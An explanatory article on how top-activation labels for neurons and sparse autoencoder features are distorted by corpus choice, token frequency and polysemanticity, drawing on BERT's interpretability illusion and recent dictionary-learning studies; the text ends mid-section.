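# How token frequency and multiple meanings distort feature labels taken from top activations

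## How does a neuron or dictionary feature get its label?

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. A neuron is one position in such a list, so it has one value for each token, and most of these values are usually at or near zero. Researchers say a neuron fires on a token when its value there is clearly above zero.

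To label a neuron, researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly, and write down what those passages have in common, such as "legal terms". In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trace this method back to work such as Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 study of image classifiers, in which people looked at the images that activated a neuron most strongly. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to read the passages and write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Later that year, two other groups applied the method to dictionary features.

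### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are hard to label briefly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as firing in response to many unrelated features, where a feature is some property of the input.

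The leading explanation for neurons with multiple meanings is superposition. When a network needs to represent more features than it has neurons, it can give each feature its own direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often the features occurred. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colors in two dimensions. The colors can be drawn as three arrows of length 1, 120 degrees apart. If only red is present, a readout along the red arrow gives 1, and readouts along the other two give −0.5, which the network can cut to zero. If red and green are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. This method therefore works as long as features rarely occur together, but it makes each of the two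 neurons take part in representing several colors.

A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly but has to guess among three tokens for the other inputs, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its average loss is only ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors firing on both.

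A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes an activation vector **x** from the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder computes a value for each dictionary feature *i*,

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i ,$$

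where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from those values and the directions **d**ᵢ:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Training minimizes the squared error between **x** and its reconstruction plus a sparsity penalty, α Σ fᵢ(**x**). Each nonzero value adds to the penalty, so most features are zero on any one token. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest values. The same group trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

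Bricken's group and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, both found that dictionary features are generally easier to label than neurons. Unlike neurons, which are part of the model itself, these features are trained approximations, so a puzzling set of examples may reflect a badly learned feature as easily as a strange concept. Here, *unit* means either a neuron or a dictionary feature.

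Polysemanticity, a property of units that respond to several different things, is easy to confuse with polysemy, the linguists' term for a word having several senses, as "bank" does. *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025), a paper on combining models, reviews earlier work on both. Some of that work found that a word's vector represents its different senses as a sum of directions, and other work found neurons in image models that respond to several input patterns. Either property can occur without the other. An image-model neuron that fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars is polysemantic, though no ambiguous word is involved. A unit that fires on "bank" only when a river is mentioned nearby responds to one thing, even though the word has several senses.

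### From corpus to label

Suppose a dictionary contains a feature, invented for this example, that has something to do with ferries. Labeling it goes like this.

1. Run a corpus of 10 million tokens through the model and the autoencoder, and record the feature's value on every token. It is above zero on 4,000 of them.
2. Sort those 4,000 tokens by value.
3. Around each of the highest peaks cut a window of, say, 32 tokens, and mark the token where the feature fires. One window contains "the last <<ferry>> to the island leaves at six".
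4. Show the top 20 windows to a language model, the explainer, and ask what they share. It answers "ferries and ferry crossings".
5. Give that label to another language model, the scorer, and test whether it helps to predict where the feature fires.

The first step yields a firing rate of 0.04% (4,000 of 10 million tokens). This differs from token frequency, which is how often a given token appears in the corpus. If "ferry" occurs 1,500 times, its token frequency is 0.015%, regardless of how often the feature fires. The two can differ widely. In one of their dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to the token "the", each in different contexts. "The" is among the most frequent tokens, but a feature that responds to it only in mathematical prose may fire rarely.

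Labeling pipelines differ in how they choose examples. Cunningham and colleagues took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, rescaled the feature's values to whole numbers from 0 to 10, picked the 20 fragments with the highest values and passed five of them to GPT-4. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) gave their explainer 40 windows of 32 tokens, drawn from the whole range of activation strengths, because labels written from only the strongest activations were narrower. They estimated that labeling a million features costs $200, which partly explains why hardly anyone still reads the examples by hand.

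### Three tests of a label

Bills and colleagues introduced a test called simulation. The scorer sees the label and some text, and predicts the unit's value on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if the label is no help. Given the label "ferries and ferry crossings", the scorer should predict high values on "ferry" and zeros on nearly everything else. Cunningham and colleagues ran this test on five fragments with strong firings and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. They included the strong fragments because most features would hardly fire in so small a random sample. According to OpenAI's summary of the Bills project, just over 1,000 of the GPT-2 neuron labels scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly.

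In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and uses the label to predict which ones activate the unit. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo's pipeline, described its early version in July 2024, which used 50 passages on which the feature fires, five from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 20 random passages on which it does not. The scorer doesn't have to identify the token responsible, so a passage about an island timetable counts as a hit for the ferry label no matter where in the passage the feature fires.

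Fuzzing tests a label against individual tokens. Every passage activates the unit, but some have marks around the tokens that activate it and others have marks around different tokens. The scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. For the ferry feature, it should accept marks around "ferry" and reject marks around "six". EleutherAI used 70 passages per feature, 50 with correct marks and 20 with marks on randomly chosen tokens.

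Disagreement between fuzzing and detection can be useful. Paulo and colleagues point out that a label with the right token but the wrong context can still do well at fuzzing while doing worse at detection, especially when the token is common. Both tests cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, so they suit large dictionaries. A good result on any of the three tests can still mislead, depending on which passages it uses.

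### Public label databases

Most people meet these labels on Neuronpedia, an open platform created by Johnny Lin, where users can search more than 50 million features and other vectors from dozens of models. Its older labels come from a method based on that of Bills and colleagues. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) explained that the site added another method because some features have much more to do with the next token than with the one they fire on, and the old prompt did not bring this out. One such feature was labeled "citation numbers". The new method also lists the tokens that follow each activation peak and the output tokens whose probability the feature raises most. The token after the peak was always "8", so the label became "say 8".

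A later variant, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the explainer 24 tokens around each peak and the ten most promoted output tokens, and leaves more to the explainer's judgment. Its recent labels include "browser developer tools" and "garnishes or decorations". In one entry, the label field contains the explainer's entire reasoning, which runs for many hundreds of words without reaching a conclusion.

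Neuronpedia's record for one feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B is typical of the information users have about a feature. It lists the label "at least 6 months", the name of the small Gemini model that wrote the label, and the note "No Scores". The feature fires on 0.001% of tokens across 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or roughly 1,200 times in 122 million tokens.

An experimental method can also label a feature without any examples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) fed dictionary directions directly into a model trained to translate activations into English, and some of the labels were passable. Lin and Chanin call the exercise "super unscientific" and say they do not know why it sometimes works.

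### What a label claims

The label "this feature fires on ferries" contains two claims. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) interprets such a label to mean that the unit activates on "all and only" the texts that refer to the concept. The "only" part is measured by precision, the share of the unit's firings that fit the label, and the "all" part by sensitivity, the share of texts fitting the label on which the unit fires.

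Suppose that 2,400 of the ferry feature's 4,000 firings are on references to ferries, and that the corpus contains 3,000 such references. Then precision is 2,400 / 4,000, or 60%, and sensitivity is 2,400 / 3,000, or 80%. The explainer received only the 20 windows with the strongest firings, all of them about ferries. These are 0.5% of the firings, and the other 3,980 may not resemble them, so the 20 windows alone are compatible with any precision from 0.5% to 100%. They give no information about sensitivity, because a list of firings cannot include the 600 references to ferries on which the feature stayed at zero.

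Bricken and colleagues measured both precision and sensitivity for a feature that fires on Arabic script, an unusually easy case because a program can recognize the script from its character codes. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its value exceeds 5, so anyone who read only the strongest examples would have thought the feature almost perfectly precise. The feature also misses some Arabic script. In the examples they inspected, it doesn't fire on the Arabic prefix for "the", which activates a different feature, and when the model splits an Arabic character into two tokens, it typically fires only on the last.

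Papers use different terms for these measures, and one difference can reverse the meaning of a result. Bricken's group calls precision "specificity". EleutherAI treats the label as a classifier that predicts the firings, which swaps precision and recall. The share of firings that fit the label is then the label's *recall*, and the share of fitting texts on which the unit fires is the label's *precision*. In their example, a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", so the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. Every firing fits that label, but the feature doesn't fire on most occurrences of the word. The unit therefore has perfect precision and poor sensitivity under that label, while EleutherAI would say that the label has high recall and low precision.

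Measuring sensitivity requires texts that were not selected for making the unit fire. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used a language model to write them. For each feature, the model read 15 activating passages, such as several that mention watermelons, and wrote ten similar ones. The feature's score is the share of the new passages on which it fires. Most features scored well, but of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not seem to explain the failures, since human judges rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. The 6% is probably an underestimate, because the study had already dropped about four fifths of its 10,000 sampled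 features, either for firing too rarely or for failing to fire on shortened versions of their own examples.

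## Why can the strongest examples suggest the wrong concept?

A unit's strongest examples can only come from the corpus that the researcher ran through the model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) changed only the corpus and found that a neuron's apparent meaning often changed too. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It turns text into vectors for tasks such as search and classification, rather than writing text as a chatbot does.

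"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" opens with the example of neuron 221 in the model's last layer. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Someone who saw only that list would probably label the neuron "song titles". Among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, the top ones opened with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top ones described people handling objects, such as pulling a document out of a briefcase or a business card from a pocket. Each list is coherent, but no short label covers all three. A label based on one list would also probably do well in a test that used passages from the same corpus.

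### The experiment

A random sample of 203,736 Wikipedia sentences brought the total to 624,712 sentences in four corpora. BERT puts a special token at the start of every input, and researchers often use the final layer's 768 numbers for that token as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues did the same, so a neuron here is one of those numbers, and its top ten are the ten sentences in a corpus that give it the highest values.

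As a control, they also ranked the sentences along random directions. A random direction **v** is a list of 768 random weights, and a sentence with vector **x** gets the score ⟨**x**, **v**⟩, the weighted sum of its 768 numbers. A neuron is a direction with one weight equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.

Two annotators then looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern shared by at least three of the sentences. They knew which corpus the set came from, but not whether it was a top ten or a random draw.

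| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. The average would be 1 if each neuron had a single meaning that appeared in all four.

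These are small samples. The paper refers to 25 neurons, but 25 is also the sum of the sets from the four corpora, which supplied five to eight each. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the standard Wilson formula yields 95% intervals of 61–91% for neurons, 66–91% for random directions and 5–31% for random sentences. Samples this small could miss a real difference of ten or even twenty points between neurons and random directions, but chance does not explain the gap between either group and the random sentences.

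### Why a random direction gets a coherent top ten

Nobody chose the random directions and BERT's training had no reason to favor them, yet their top tens looked as meaningful as those of the neurons. The explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. Let **x** be the sentence with the highest score along a direction **v** of length 1, and let **y** be any other sentence. Their scores can't differ by more than the distance between them:

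$$|\langle \mathbf{x},\mathbf{v}\rangle-\langle \mathbf{y},\mathbf{v}\rangle| \le \lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\rVert .$$

The close neighbors of the highest-scoring sentence therefore also score high, and neighbors tend to be about the same thing.

Suppose a corpus covers 200 topics with 50 sentences each. Along a random direction, the topics' average scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sentences on each topic vary around its average with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest topic average will typically be about 2.7, and the second highest about 2.4. The ten best sentences on the top topic then score between roughly 2.9 and 3.2, while the best sentence on the second topic reaches only about 2.85. The top ten sentences are therefore all about one topic, even though the direction has nothing to do with it. If scores varied more within each topic,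 two or three topics would share the list, which is closer to what the annotators saw. In a second corpus with different topics, a different topic would score highest along the same direction.

Annotators agreed on a pattern nearly six times as often in neurons' top tens as in random sets, which is good evidence that the model's vectors are organized by subject or style. But in the control, they agreed on a pattern equally often in the top tens for random directions, so a coherent top ten is almost no evidence that the neuron itself stands for the concept, which is what someone claims by labeling it "song titles".

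### Narrow corpora, local clusters and eager readers

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to three causes. One is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of English. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector, with high accuracy for most corpora. When the team compared the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in each of two corpora, the activation ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every sentence in one list had a higher activation than every sentence in the other, so pooling the two corpora would have returned one corpus's list unchanged. Adding more text to a corpus therefore doesn't guarantee a more varied top ten.

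They also distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A *global* concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A *dataset-level* concept has a direction too, but it works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
- A *local* concept is just a cluster. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no direction leads steadily towards them.

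A label such as "this neuron detects mathematics" implies a global concept. According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, the concept people notice in a top ten is usually local. To test this, they found the ten nearest neighbors of each top-ten sentence in the full 768-dimensional space. They then compared how similar the sentence was to those neighbors with how similar the top-ten sentences were to each other, and scored the overlap between the two distributions from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without one (p = 0.0004). This test alone can't distinguish a local concept from a global one, but a global concept would not change with the corpus.

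The paper concludes that the patterns come primarily from local clusters, which seems stronger than the result allows. Both averages are close to zero, and the difference was not statistically significant within either of the two Wikipedia corpora alone. The test makes it likely that clusters contribute to the coherence, but it does not establish how much of it they explain.

Some sentences appeared in the top tens of many neurons. One Quora question, about a word in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top tens of 56. The 768 neurons have 7,680 top-ten places, but only 4,551 different questions filled them. The 1% of questions that lay farthest, on average, from all the others filled 48% of the places. Anyone who browses many neurons may therefore see several similar labels that all come from the same few odd sentences. These outliers don't fully explain the illusion, though, since it persisted after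 the team removed the most distant 1% of questions, and even after they removed 10%.

The remaining cause is that annotators differ in how readily they see patterns. Some found about one pattern for every two sets, and one found 1.6 per set. On random sentences, where there was usually nothing to find, the two annotators disagreed 38% of the time. However, the same people found far fewer patterns in random sentences, which limits how much the annotators can explain.

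### Do any directions keep their meaning?

Bolukbasi and colleagues found some evidence of global concepts with a method that uses the whole range of activations. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus's sentences by activation and divided the list into five equal groups. They counted how often a token occurred in each group and checked whether the count rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. In the Quora questions, for example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 increased. They repeated this for all 768 neurons and the 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus, about 700,000 pairs.

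| Corpora in which the count rises or falls steadily | Share of neuron–token pairs |
|---|---|
| One given corpus | 22.7–29.6% |
| Two given corpora | 7.4–10.9% |
| Three given corpora | 3.0–4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Five numbers can come in 120 orders, of which one rises steadily and one falls steadily, so chance alone would produce a steady trend in 2/120, or 1.7%, of pairs. That figure applies to a single corpus, so it isn't comparable with the 1.9% in the last row, which covers all four. Chance would produce a steady trend in all four corpora for less than one pair in ten million. For a stricter comparison, we can multiply the four single-corpus rates, assuming that a trend in one corpus has no bearing on the others. This gives 0.5%, about a quarter of what the team observed.

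So some directions carry information that holds across corpora, but they are a small share of those that look meaningful in any one corpus. The count rose in all four corpora for 0.8% of pairs and fell in all four for another 0.8%. In the remaining few tenths of a percent, it rose in some corpora and fell in others. The tokens with the steadiest trends were the quotation mark, "can", "is", "are" and "was". These are not the kind of concepts people hope to find in a top ten, although "god" was also in the top twenty.

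### Does the problem extend beyond BERT?

The study used one vector per sentence, while most labels today describe activations on individual tokens. It covered only the last layer, apart from an informal look at layers 2 and 7 that suggested the same problem. It did not test sparse autoencoders, which researchers were not yet applying to language models in this way.

The BERT neurons may also be especially hard to interpret. The 768 numbers belong to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and the model's design gives no single position in it a special role. Cunningham and colleagues also found that single positions in the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions in Pythia, a family of models that predict the next token. The neurons that OpenAI labeled in GPT-2 are inside a layer, and their values pass through a function that acts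 on each neuron separately, which can lead training to align concepts with individual neurons. The tie between neurons and random directions in BERT may therefore be weak evidence about neurons inside layers.

Labels in image models also depend on the data used to find them. *Network Dissection*, an older labeling method, compares the image regions that activate a neuron with regions that people have marked as "sky", "bed" and so on. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) applied it to the same neurons with two image collections. Of the 123 neurons that responded strongly in both, 69 received very different labels. Only 7 of those 69 responded strongly to both of their labels, so few of the differences seem to arise because a neuron has several meanings and each collection brought out a different one.

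Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their work may avoid the illusion. They studied neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia whose output weights closely match the vector of one token, so that the neuron promotes that token as the next word. Such a neuron's role is more likely to stay the same across corpora, and the weights provide evidence for it beyond the top examples. The examples came from the Pile, which was designed to mix code, books, academic papers and other text. Of 50 sets of top prompts, all drew on at least two parts of the Pile and 46 drew on at least three.

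This defense is reasonable for neurons of that type, which Neo and colleagues selected because their weights point to one token. It doesn't cover neurons in general, and a mixed corpus helps only if the top examples are mixed too. As Neo and colleagues acknowledge, a neuron that reaches its maximum in just one kind of text could still mislead. They did not label the same neurons separately on different corpora, so their argument is untested.

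### Random controls for dictionary features

Dictionary features do better against random directions than BERT's neurons did, at least in some layers. Cunningham and colleagues labeled 150 features and 150 random directions from Pythia-70M's residual stream and scored the labels by simulation. The features scored far higher in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth, and in the final layer they did little better than the alternatives. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found no difference between neurons and random directions in BERT's final layer. On Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 50 randomly chosen features with 50 neurons by hand. The neurons were significantly less interpretable and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. This comparison favors dictionary features but did not include random directions.

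In a newer control, described in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 2B while holding some of the autoencoders' own weights at or near random starting values. Each label came from up to 15 top examples. The team scored it by detection on 50 activating passages and 50 others, so guessing would score 0.5. Normal autoencoders averaged 0.90, and those whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points averaged 0.88.

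The 0.88 is less damning than it sounds, because in that version the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, could learn freely, and the decoder directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. The version with a frozen encoder is more like the BERT control. In it, a random projection determines what activates each feature, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder. About 30% of those features scored above 0.7. Random projections of a modern model's activations can therefore produce features with respectable labels, but the gap to trained features is much wider than the one between BERT's neurons and random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also cautions that these controls leave part of the dictionary free to learn. It cites a test in which a frozen decoder did markedly worse than a trained one, but that test measured how well edits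 to a few features could control the model's behavior on one task and did not involve labels.

### Changing the language

The closest recent counterpart to changing BERT's corpus is *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026). The study took Neuronpedia labels for dictionary features of Gemma 3 27B and checked whether the features still fired when the same sentence appeared in another language or alphabet. It used 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without loss.

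Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a subject, such as "political leaders". At layer 53 of 62, these features failed to fire on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 15.4% of the original Russian sentences and 30.1% of the Serbian ones. The same Serbian words had a failure rate of 25.6% in Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic. A layer 40 feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Failure rates were higher for forms that are probably rarer in training data.

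This problem differs from that of neuron 221. In a manual check, the labels were largely accurate for the features' own top examples, and the features did respond to the right subject in more than one language. But the labels got the range wrong. "Olympic athletes" should have been something like "Olympic athletes, less reliably in Serbian". The features' sensitivity, in the previous section's sense, depends on the language, and the labels don't show this. The exact rates need some caution because Karne chose features that already fired in English and Russian, which makes the gap between those languages and Serbian an upper bound. The test also covered only the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired on the word "skier" but not on the last token would count as a failure.

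A direct repeat of the BERT experiment would require labeling the same dictionary features afresh from several corpora, which neither Korznikov and colleagues nor Karne did. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) measures how much a neuron's label varies by using the bootstrap, which draws many resampled versions of the data. It reports a set of candidate concepts with a guaranteed probability of including the true one. The guarantee covers only the kind of text that was resampled. For example, resampling the Quora questions a thousand times would produce many versions of the song list for neuron 221, but none of them would include a pilot ramming a bomber.

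## How do common tokens get into the labels?

Even within a single corpus, token frequency affects which examples activate a unit most strongly. A few tokens, such as "the" and the comma, occur constantly, while most are rare. Common tokens have more chances to reach an extreme value, they appear in nearly every passage an explainer reads, and dictionaries learn frequent patterns more readily than rare ones. A label that names a common token may be false, if the token has nothing to do with why the unit fires, or true but narrow, since some units do detect a single word.

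### More occurrences, higher maxima

In a hypothetical example, a neuron's value on a token varies with the surrounding text. The corpus has 10 million tokens, including 100,000 occurrences of "that" and 100 of "harbor". The neuron's values on each of these two tokens follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 0 for "that" and 1.5 for "harbor", so the neuron responds more to "harbor" on average.

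The expected maximum of *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is

$$E[M_n]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx ,$$

where φ is the density and Φ the probability of a value below *x*. This gives about 2.5 for 100 draws, 3.2 for 1,000, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.4 for 100,000. The highest value on "harbor" will therefore be around 1.5 + 2.5 = 4.0, and the highest on "that" around 4.4. In roughly four out of five such corpora, "that" takes first place.

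About 18 of the top 20 examples will be occurrences of "that", and only two will be "harbor". Each occurrence of "harbor" is about 108 times as likely to make the list, but "that" occurs 1,000 times as often. For "harbor" to fill half the list, its mean activation would have to be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean for "that". More text helps only slowly, since the corpus would have to be about 50 times as large for the two tokens' expected maximum activations to be equal.

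Frequency ratios in real text can be well above 1,000. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) reports that many short token sequences in a large web corpus occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence.

The size of the effect depends on how quickly large deviations become rare. With exponential noise, which produces more extreme values, 1,000 times as many draws raise the expected maximum by 6.9 standard deviations instead of 1.9. With uniform noise, which has a hard upper limit, they raise it by only 0.03. The calculation also assumes that values on both tokens have the same standard deviation. If the standard deviation for "harbor" were 1.5, its expected maximum would be about 5.3 and "harbor" would usually come first. The calculation also assumes that occurrences are independent. If most of the 100,000 occurrences came from copies of a few hundred sentences, they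 would count as far fewer draws.

The argument also fails for a unit that responds to one token much more strongly than to any other, because chance variation can't make up so large a difference. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the tokens that most activate each feature in GPT-2 Small. For features that detect a single word, the tenth-strongest token reached about 30% of the top value, compared with about 65% for other features. The extreme-value problem is therefore most serious for units with weak preferences among many tokens. The calculation can't establish how many real units are like this, so that has to be measured.

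### Words that every window contains

A common token can appear in a unit's label even if the unit never fires on it, because the explainer reads whole windows of text. Punctuation marks and function words are the most likely to do so. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the classical division between content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and function words, which mark grammatical structure and include prepositions, determiners and pronouns.

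If "the" makes up 5% of tokens and occurrences are independent, the chance that a 32-token window contains at least one is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. About 16 of 20 windows will therefore contain it, whatever the unit responds to. The comma, at 4%, will be in about 15. "Harbor", at 0.001%, would appear by chance in about one window in 3,000, so its presence in even three of the 20 would probably not be due to chance. An explainer that looks for what the windows share, without considering how common it is elsewhere, can easily put "the" in the label.

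Marking the token where the unit fires reduces this risk, but it also draws attention to the wording. In *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave a GPT-4o model the five text spans (up to ten tokens each) that most activated each feature of a dictionary for Mistral 7B. The spans for one feature included "Pine View School again" and "Echoed through the valley, again", and the model labeled it 'Repetition of the word "again" in various contexts'. Another feature's spans were all versions of "bring to a boil, reduce heat", and its label mentioned cooking instructions.

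Wu and colleagues call this frequency bias and trace it to how people write. In their model of text, the topic changes slowly from word to word, and each word depends on both the starting topic and the local changes since. A text of *N* tokens therefore has one topic but *N* local patterns of wording. An autoencoder that reconstructs each token separately isn't trained to separate the two, so one feature may contain both, and the wording dominates its strongest examples.

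This plausibly explains why labels tend to name words rather than subjects, but it rests on an assumed model of text. It also doesn't show that the label "again" is wrong. Wu and colleagues mainly object that such labels are less useful for changing a model's behavior.

Some labels that name punctuation are uninformative. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested labels by detection on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The label "Punctuation marks" scored 0.49, which is about chance. Nearly every passage contains punctuation, so the label doesn't help pick out those that activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose chose this example partly for its low score, so it doesn't show how common such labels are. The score also doesn't prove the label false, because the label would be true of a feature that fires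 only on certain semicolons and would still score poorly.

The opposite case is harder to spot. A label in the same set described definite articles and other words common in legal language, such as disclaimers and licensing terms, and it scored 0.91. A scorer could probably do about as well by looking only for legal language, so the high score doesn't show whether "the" belongs in the label. Fuzzing would be more informative because it tests whether the marked tokens are the right ones.

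### Why dictionaries favor frequent features

Better examples can't reveal a concept that the dictionary never learned. An autoencoder's training error is an average over tokens, so missing something that occurs on one token in 16 adds about 20,000 times as much to that error as missing something equally strong that occurs on one in 316,000.

Korznikov and colleagues used this range of frequencies in a test with artificial data. They generated 3,200 true features as random directions in 100 dimensions, and made each activation vector a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 dictionary features and an average of 20 active at a time, to match the data. They counted a true feature as recovered if some dictionary direction closely matched it.

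All four types explained about 71% of the variance, meaning their squared error was 29% of what they would get by always predicting the average vector. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of values for each vector, recovered 43%.

A dictionary can reconstruct its input well while missing most of the true features, because most features are rarely active. In this setup, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%.

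Frequency is only part of the reason for the low numbers. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally frequent, the three weaker types still recovered almost nothing (3 of 3,200 in one case), so they fail for other reasons too. The effect of frequency is clearer in TopK, whose recovery was 99.9% with equal frequencies and 43% with unequal ones.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured how a dictionary divides its capacity when it is too small. They arranged 800 true features in ten groups of 80 and trained TopK autoencoders with only 80 dictionary features. If group *i* occurs with probability *pᵢ*, the number of dictionary features it received was approximately

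$$D_i = 80\cdot\frac{p_i^{1.4}}{\sum_j p_j^{1.4}} .$$

When the most common group is ten times as frequent as the rarest, the formula gives the most common group about 38 features and the rarest 1.5. Dividing the features in proportion to frequency would give them 27 and 2.7. Common groups get more than a proportional share because the exponent is above 1.

Something similar can happen with real data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for a feature that responds to purple underparts in bird photographs. Too few of the birds had purple underparts for the autoencoder to learn such a feature, and none of the four images retrieved for the concept showed them.

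Two papers from October 2026 suggest that the preference can be avoided. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary gradient descent learns rarely active features more slowly. It proves that a reweighted update gives rare and common features the same local learning rate. On artificial data, the paper's method detected rare features with few misses or false alarms.

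*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) changed how the network chooses which features are active. A standard encoder computes all the values in one pass, whereas the new method solves a small optimization problem for each activation vector. The paper tested it in 16 artificial settings, with 3,072 to 12,288 true features and frequencies ranging from equal to very unequal. The standard designs did much worse as the dictionary grew and the frequencies became more unequal, while the new method recovered nearly all the true features in all 16 settings. Its advantage on real models is harder to judge because nobody knows their true features. The dictionaries behind most public labels use one-pass encoders.

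### From frequent features to frequent tokens

The artificial tests concern how often a feature is active, which may not match how often any token appears. Dooms and Wilhelm found that a model's activation vector is often close to the one it would produce for the last few tokens alone. An autoencoder can therefore reduce its error considerably by memorizing common tokens and short phrases.

In a widely used set of dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an estimated 35–45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens, and an estimated almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Reconstruction was also more accurate for more frequent tokens. The most common tokens tended to have a feature of their own, while less common ones tended to share a feature with tokens of similar meaning.

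Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to add a table with one learned vector per token, which the decoder adds to its output:

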